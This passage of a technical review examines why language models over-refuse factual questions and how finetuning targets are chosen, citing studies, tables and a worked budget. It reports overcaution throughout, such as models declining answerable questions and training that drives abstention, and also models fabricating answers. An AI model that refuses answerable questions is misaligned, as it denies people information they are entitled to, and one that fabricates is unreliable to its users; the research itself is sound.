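A model that has learned to decline some questions about obscure athletes may also decline questions about obscure songs. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a possible mechanism for this in Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Some features were active almost only on names the model knew, and others almost only on names it didn't. The same features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated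 the unknown-name feature.

These features affect whether the model refuses. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-name feature led it to make up an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

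The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention after training on unknown facts, although neither study shows that the two have the same cause.

The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so chat finetuning apparently used a signal that already existed. In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar result for its model Claude, in which a tendency to refuse is active by default and a known-entity feature turns it off. On this account, the model may fabricate an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question.

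A shared feature would explain how refusal can spread from athletes to songs. If training links "I don't know" to the unknown-name feature, the model should refuse whenever that feature is active, whatever the question is about. But Ferrando and colleagues studied models that had already been finetuned for chat, and didn't test whether refusal training creates or strengthens this link. One test would be to train a model to refuse only questions about unknown athletes, then remove the feature and check whether the model stops refusing questions about unknown songs.

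Even if the link exists, it can't explain refusals about single facts, because the features, like KEEN's scores, apply to a name as a whole. They separate names for which the model got at least two attributes right from names for which it got none, and the researchers dropped the names in between. A model that relied on these features alone would fabricate obscure facts about famous people, and might decline an easy question because of a typo in the name.

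Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared "I don't know" with refusals of harmful or private requests. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, one makes an unsafe request, and the other two are harmless versions that the model should answer. In six models, they measured how the hidden states changed between each refused prompt and its harmless version. Both kinds of refusal shifted the hidden states in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. The directions became clearly different only in the last layers, where "I don't know" was associated with words about uncertainty and safety refusals with words about law and privacy.

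A probe trained on safety refusals also classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Training for one kind of refusal may therefore affect the other. When Son and colleagues prepared their models, teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

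Their knowledge prompts are mostly about things that don't exist, like the Leogoteo, or that nobody could look up. Refusing those may take little more than noticing an unfamiliar name. The difficult cases for a trainer are real facts about familiar subjects that the model doesn't know. These internal signals don't yet show how a model could learn to decline questions about those facts without also declining ones it can answer.

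## How should the target for each training example be chosen?

After estimating what a model knows, a trainer has to use each estimate to choose a target. The main options require different kinds of evidence, and mistakes with them cause different kinds of problems.

| Option | When it makes sense | What the trainer needs to know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the gold answer | The model can already give it | Whether plain questions bring out the answer, which repeated sampling tests | The model practises asserting things it doesn't know, and long training makes it forget other facts |
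| Leave the example out | The tests disagree or the result is borderline | A rough estimate is enough | Usually one lost example, but more if a whole relation disappears |
| Rewrite the answer | A long answer mixes known and unknown claims | Which claims the model knows | Thinner answers, or leftover claims that encourage fabrication |
| Train on "I don't know" | The model fails in every reasonable context | Whether several prompts and contexts all fail | The model withholds facts it knows, including on similar questions |
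| Teach the fact and protect old ones | Users need the fact and won't have a document that states it | A set of known facts, for protection and for measuring forgetting | Lost facts, or a false gold answer that the model now believes |

Training on the gold answer calls for good evidence that the model knows the fact, while "I don't know" calls for good evidence that it doesn't. A single threshold is therefore a poor way to choose between them. Let p be the probability that the model knows a fact, given the test results. Suppose that leaving an example out costs d, training on the gold answer to an unknown fact costs g, and training the model to abstain on a known fact costs r. A correct choice costs nothing. Compared with leaving the example out, the gold answer is better if

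(1 − p)g < d,

and "I don't know" is better if

pr < d.

With d = 1, g = 4 and r = 10, the trainer should use the gold answer when p is above 0.75, use "I don't know" when p is below 0.10, and leave the example out when p is between those thresholds. These values are invented, and real ones depend on the application and the length of training. For example, early stopping avoided most of the harm from unknown facts in the 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, so stopping early would make g small.

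Some trainers don't need to sort facts by whether the model already knows them. Kaplan and colleagues suggest freezing some layers when a model should learn a format but no new facts, as in some alignment or privacy work, and using self-distillation when it should also learn new facts.

### What developers have documented

Meta's report on its 2024 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), adopts the principle that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. It describes this procedure:

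1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample Llama 3's responses to the question.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether the responses are correct, with the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative they are.
6. If the responses are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

The snippet replaces a gold answer, so the procedure works on any subject in the pretraining data. The refusal rule also catches errors that the model repeats every time, which a check for agreement among its answers would miss, and it doesn't assign refusals to questions the model sometimes answers correctly. However, all the questions come from text the model was trained on. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store most such facts but often fail to recall them, so some of the refusals probably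 cover facts that Llama 3 has stored.

Meta's description doesn't give the number of responses per question or the effect of the refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites results from the HalluLens benchmark, where Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers in one task but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. Too many refusal targets would produce this pattern, but the model also went through many other kinds of training, so the pattern can't be traced to this step.

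Preference training can directly discourage unnecessary refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes an entry in a competition that added a point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer. The team first used "I don't know" as the target for queries its system couldn't answer, even with retrieval, and reference answers for the rest. It then used DPO to train the model to prefer "I don't know" over a false answer, and a correct answer over "I don't know".

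Later stages of training can change abstention more than SFT does. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked published versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 biographies. The model refused 9 of them after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims that a fact-checking system supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. A trainer who plans further stages should therefore measure over-refusal again after each one.

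*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) replaces fixed targets with a reward of 1 for a response that is correct or openly uncertain and 0 for a wrong one. After this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, mostly ones it would have answered wrongly. Abstaining always earns the full reward, so answering has an equal expected reward only when the model is certain to be correct, and a lower one otherwise. Presumably, only the penalty for moving away from the original model stopped it from abstaining on everything.

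### Targets that the model writes itself

If human-written answers contain facts that are new to the model, one remedy is to train it on answers it generates itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* by training Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people and evaluating it on 183 others. The pretrained model generated some of the training biographies on its own and others with retrieved text in its prompt. The table also includes models trained with DPO.

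| Llama 2 7B | Share of facts that were true | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before finetuning, with retrieved text | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate over less accurate biographies of its own | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
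| DPO, biographies written with retrieval over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, yet training on them produced a less accurate model. After SFT the difference was only 2.2 points, which could easily be noise with 183 people. The difference after DPO was far too large to be noise, but unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause. One set of DPO pairs differed in measured accuracy and the other in source, so the model trained on the second set may also have learned to imitate the detail of the retrieved text.

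The full method, FLAME, replaces human-written targets only for instructions that call for facts. A model first classifies each instruction by whether it does. A request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon keeps its human-written target. If the request is for a brief history of coffee, the pretrained model is given five similar instructions with their human answers as examples and writes ten responses, which become the targets.

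Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 70B and about 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The number of false facts per biography fell from 26.8 with SFT on the human answers to 19.5, and the number of true facts fell from 21.1 to 19.9. The model followed instructions about equally well. On another set of prompts that call for knowledge, the share of true facts was 54.4% with human answers and 54.2% with FLAME.

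Two later comparisons on biographies found no benefit from finetuning a model on targets it wrote itself. With Qwen 3 4B, Becker and colleagues measured 34.0% supported claims for self-written targets and 36.0% for human answers. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, measured 30.3% and 32.7%, respectively, with Llama 3 8B.

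The likely problem is that a model's own answers can contain fabrications, and training on them encourages more. Before finetuning, 53% of the facts in biographies written by Llama 2 70B were true, compared with 39% for the 7B version. Targets that a model writes itself may therefore suit models that already know the subject well, but the three studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

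### Long answers that mix known and unknown claims

Sorting whole examples into known and unknown doesn't work well for long answers. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 Open Assistant responses into 64,301 claims, of which 62% depended on factual or similar knowledge. Their test classed 79% of those as known to Qwen 3 4B. But only 1,127 responses, about a third, contained no unknown claim, so dropping the rest would discard about two thirds of the data.

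In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested each claim by the probability the model assigned to it in context, then removed the most uncertain quarter. Llama 3.1 8B became more truthful after training on the remaining claims, but a judge model rated its answers as less helpful. Because the cut-off is relative, this method would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model knew them all.

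The UNIT method keeps the whole answer and adds a list of the claims the model is uncertain about. The finetuned models learned to write such lists, but the lists did a poor job of identifying false claims. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was between 50% and 55%, where chance is 50%. Even the best threshold on the uncertainty scores reached only about 62%. Such a list can still warn users that something may be wrong, but they would have to check most of the answer anyway.

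Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, uses questions to test whether the base model knows each claim in a response. GPT-5 mini writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

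One response correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy, so the rewritten response left the figure out. Another response named "Dear Prudence" as the source of some lyrics. Qwen always attributed them to a U2 song, so the target became a refusal.

The table compares several kinds of target for Qwen 3 4B. The false-claim counts are estimates from the reported percentages, and all counts exclude claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. WildHalu's questions cover 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

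| Targets | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies refused, of 500 | WildHalu: true / false claims | WildHalu refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 / 2,500 | 2 |
| The model's own answers (FLAME) | 5,066 / 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 / 2,900 | 6 |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 3,663 / 5,000 | 6 | 7,842 / 1,900 | 1 |
| Human answers without uncertain claims | 5,043 / 6,100 | 3 | 8,111 / 1,900 | 0 |
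| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 / 1,200 | 55 |

On biographies, Recall Rewrite avoided about 7,000 false claims and lost 2,500 true ones. On WildHalu it avoided 1,300 and lost 1,900, so the trade-off is much less attractive when the model knows more. Removing uncertain claims reduced errors on both sets and lost almost no true claims. Removal is also cheaper and is probably the better starting point unless false claims are very harmful.

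Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies comes from its 302 refusal targets. When Becker and colleagues used the same rule for claims but kept only 100 refusals, the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below the 45.1% from removing uncertain claims. The number of biographies the model refused to write fell from 252 to 66.

But refusal targets did little when the other targets contained unknown claims. In the study's best-controlled experiment, every training set had the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 prompts with answers. The researchers varied only what share of the knowledge-dependent claims in those answers the model already knew. The model refused to write 214 biographies when all of these claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. This fits Kang and colleagues' rule that a model responds to unfamiliar questions the way it was trained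 to respond to unfamiliar examples. The answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, which the researchers did not control for.

Recall Rewrite also increased over-refusal. On a test split evenly between answerable questions and questions about invented things, the model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after training on human answers. The reported precision implies that it refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%.

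Splitting text into claims introduces errors. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The response had already named Warsaw, so only the year was new, and Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers. But every question asked for both the city and the year, and the claim was removed because three answers named the wrong city. Of all the removed claims, 4.8% had support from at least six of the ten answers, and 19.2% had no contradicting answer. The rewriting step can also fail, as when it removed every reference to a song but still asked the user about "the song".

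Testing every claim this way took about 400,000 short answers from the base model, whereas SliCK would have needed 6.8 million. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $43.98, or 1.3 cents per response. That is cheap for a few thousand examples, but a million responses would cost almost $13,000 at the same rate, not including the cost of running the base model.

### Learning the facts before the skill

Liu and colleagues' method, Prereq-Tune, teaches the model every fact in the finetuning data before the model sees a target that uses it, so the trainer doesn't have to sort known facts from unknown ones. The trainer breaks the targets into single statements, paraphrases them and trains one LoRA adapter on them. It then freezes that adapter and trains a second one on the task, such as writing biographies. Finally, the trainer removes the first adapter, and the model writes about real people from its original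 knowledge.

The version for long answers used only invented people. Several knowledge adapters contained different facts about the same person, such as only a birth year or only a birthplace, and the target biography changed to match. The second adapter was trained on the same request with different correct answers, so it had to learn to use whatever knowledge was available.

After this training, 45.3% of the claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies of real people were true, compared with 32.7% after ordinary finetuning on real biographies. The biographies were shorter, averaging 16.0 claims instead of 20.8, and most of the gain came from fewer false claims. Training on the same kind of invented biographies without the first stage gave 15.4%, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on learning the facts first.

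Choosing familiar examples came close to Prereq-Tune with much less work. A model trained only on people it already knew something about reached 41.2%, although this selection did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning on medical subjects and PopQA. On PopQA, Prereq-Tune improved accuracy only from 46.4% to 47.9%.

Prereq-Tune teaches the model a skill, but removing the first adapter removes the new facts. In the question-answering experiments, the model without that adapter answered 4.0% of questions about the invented subjects in its training data, the same share as a model that had never seen those subjects. A trainer who wants the facts could keep the adapter attached, but would need to test for forgetting.

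Liu and colleagues also used invented facts to teach abstention. They could be certain that the model didn't know any fact they had left out of the knowledge adapter, so they made "I don't know" the target for those facts. Ordinary refusal training relies on estimates of what the model knows. Compared with that method, theirs reduced mistaken abstentions on known questions only from 35.5% to 33.6%, so wrong labels in the training data may explain only a small part of over-refusal.

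### A budget for 1,000 examples

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 short factual questions with gold answers, covering 12 relations, and can afford 45,000 model calls. A call here means generating or scoring one short answer. Using SliCK on every question would take 170,000. The trainer can save most of that by spending calls only where they could change a target:

| Step | Questions | Calls per question | Total calls | Result |
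|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer under each of ten few-shot prompts | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 240 always right, 250 sometimes, 510 never |
| Four samples under each of the same prompts | 510 | 40 | 20,400 | 130 right at least once, 380 never |
| Ten lists of 50 solved pairs | 380 | 10 | 3,800 | 60 right with most lists, 320 not |
| Wrong answers for training a probe | 490 | 10 | 4,900 | One wrong answer to pair with each right one |
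| Probe scores for 15 candidates in three wordings | 60 | 45 | 2,700 | Gold answer always first for 25, not for 35 |
| Checks | | | 3,100 | |

The results of the first step follow the proportions Gekhman and colleagues found for PaLM 2-S, and the other results are invented. Taking 40 samples instead of 160 weakens the evidence that a fact is unknown. If the draws were independent, 40 misses would be consistent with a success rate of up to 7.2%, compared with 1.9% after 160.

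The probe is for the 60 disputed questions, which the model answers correctly after a list of similar pairs but not otherwise. It compares the gold answer with the model's own wrong answers and with gold answers to other questions about the same relation. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also builds abstention data from a model's internal beliefs, to reduce both excessive refusals and hallucinations. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall, not truthfulness, so the probe shouldn't overrule the other tests by itself. It is used only to choose between training on the gold answer and leaving the question out.

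The final 3,100 calls are for two checks. Repeating the first step with new prompts for 250 questions shows how many labels change by chance. Asking the model questions about 50 invented names per relation reveals default answers that could be mistaken for knowledge.

| Result | Questions | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All greedy answers right | 240 | Gold answer | Tested |
| Some greedy answers right | 250 | Gold answer | Tested, and the most useful category in the 2024 study |
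| Right only in samples | 130 | Leave out | Partly tested, since long training on such facts caused forgetting |
| Right only after lists, and the probe agrees | 25 | Gold answer | Inference |
| Right only after lists, and the probe disagrees | 35 | Leave out | Inference |
| Never right, with varied answers | 200 | "I don't know" | Tested for unknown facts as a group |
| Never right, with one wrong answer repeated | 120 | "I don't know", after someone checks the gold answer | Similar to Meta's procedure, with no published measure of its effect |

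This leaves 515 gold answers and 320 refusals, which make up 38% of the set, below the 50% that Gekhman and colleagues used when they relabelled unknown facts. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, so the trainer should hold back some questions from each group and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after finetuning.

The probe isn't worth using on a dataset this small. It takes 7,600 calls, a sixth of the budget, and adds 25 gold answers. Leaving out all 60 disputed questions would be simpler. With 100,000 questions, the calls needed to train the probe would hardly matter, and there might be 6,000 disputed questions to settle.

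If users need the 320 unknown facts, "I don't know" is the wrong target for those questions. The trainer could supply the facts in documents when users ask, or teach the model the facts with self-distillation, using the 490 known questions to train the teacher.

These labels apply only to the model that was tested. Becker and colleagues tested the same 39,853 claims on two base models and classed 79.4% as known to Qwen 3 4B and 80.7% as known to OLMo 3 7B. Despite the similar totals, the two models' labels could differ on anywhere from 1% to 40% of the claims. A trainer who switches to another base model can reuse the questions, prompts and gold answers, but has to run the tests again.
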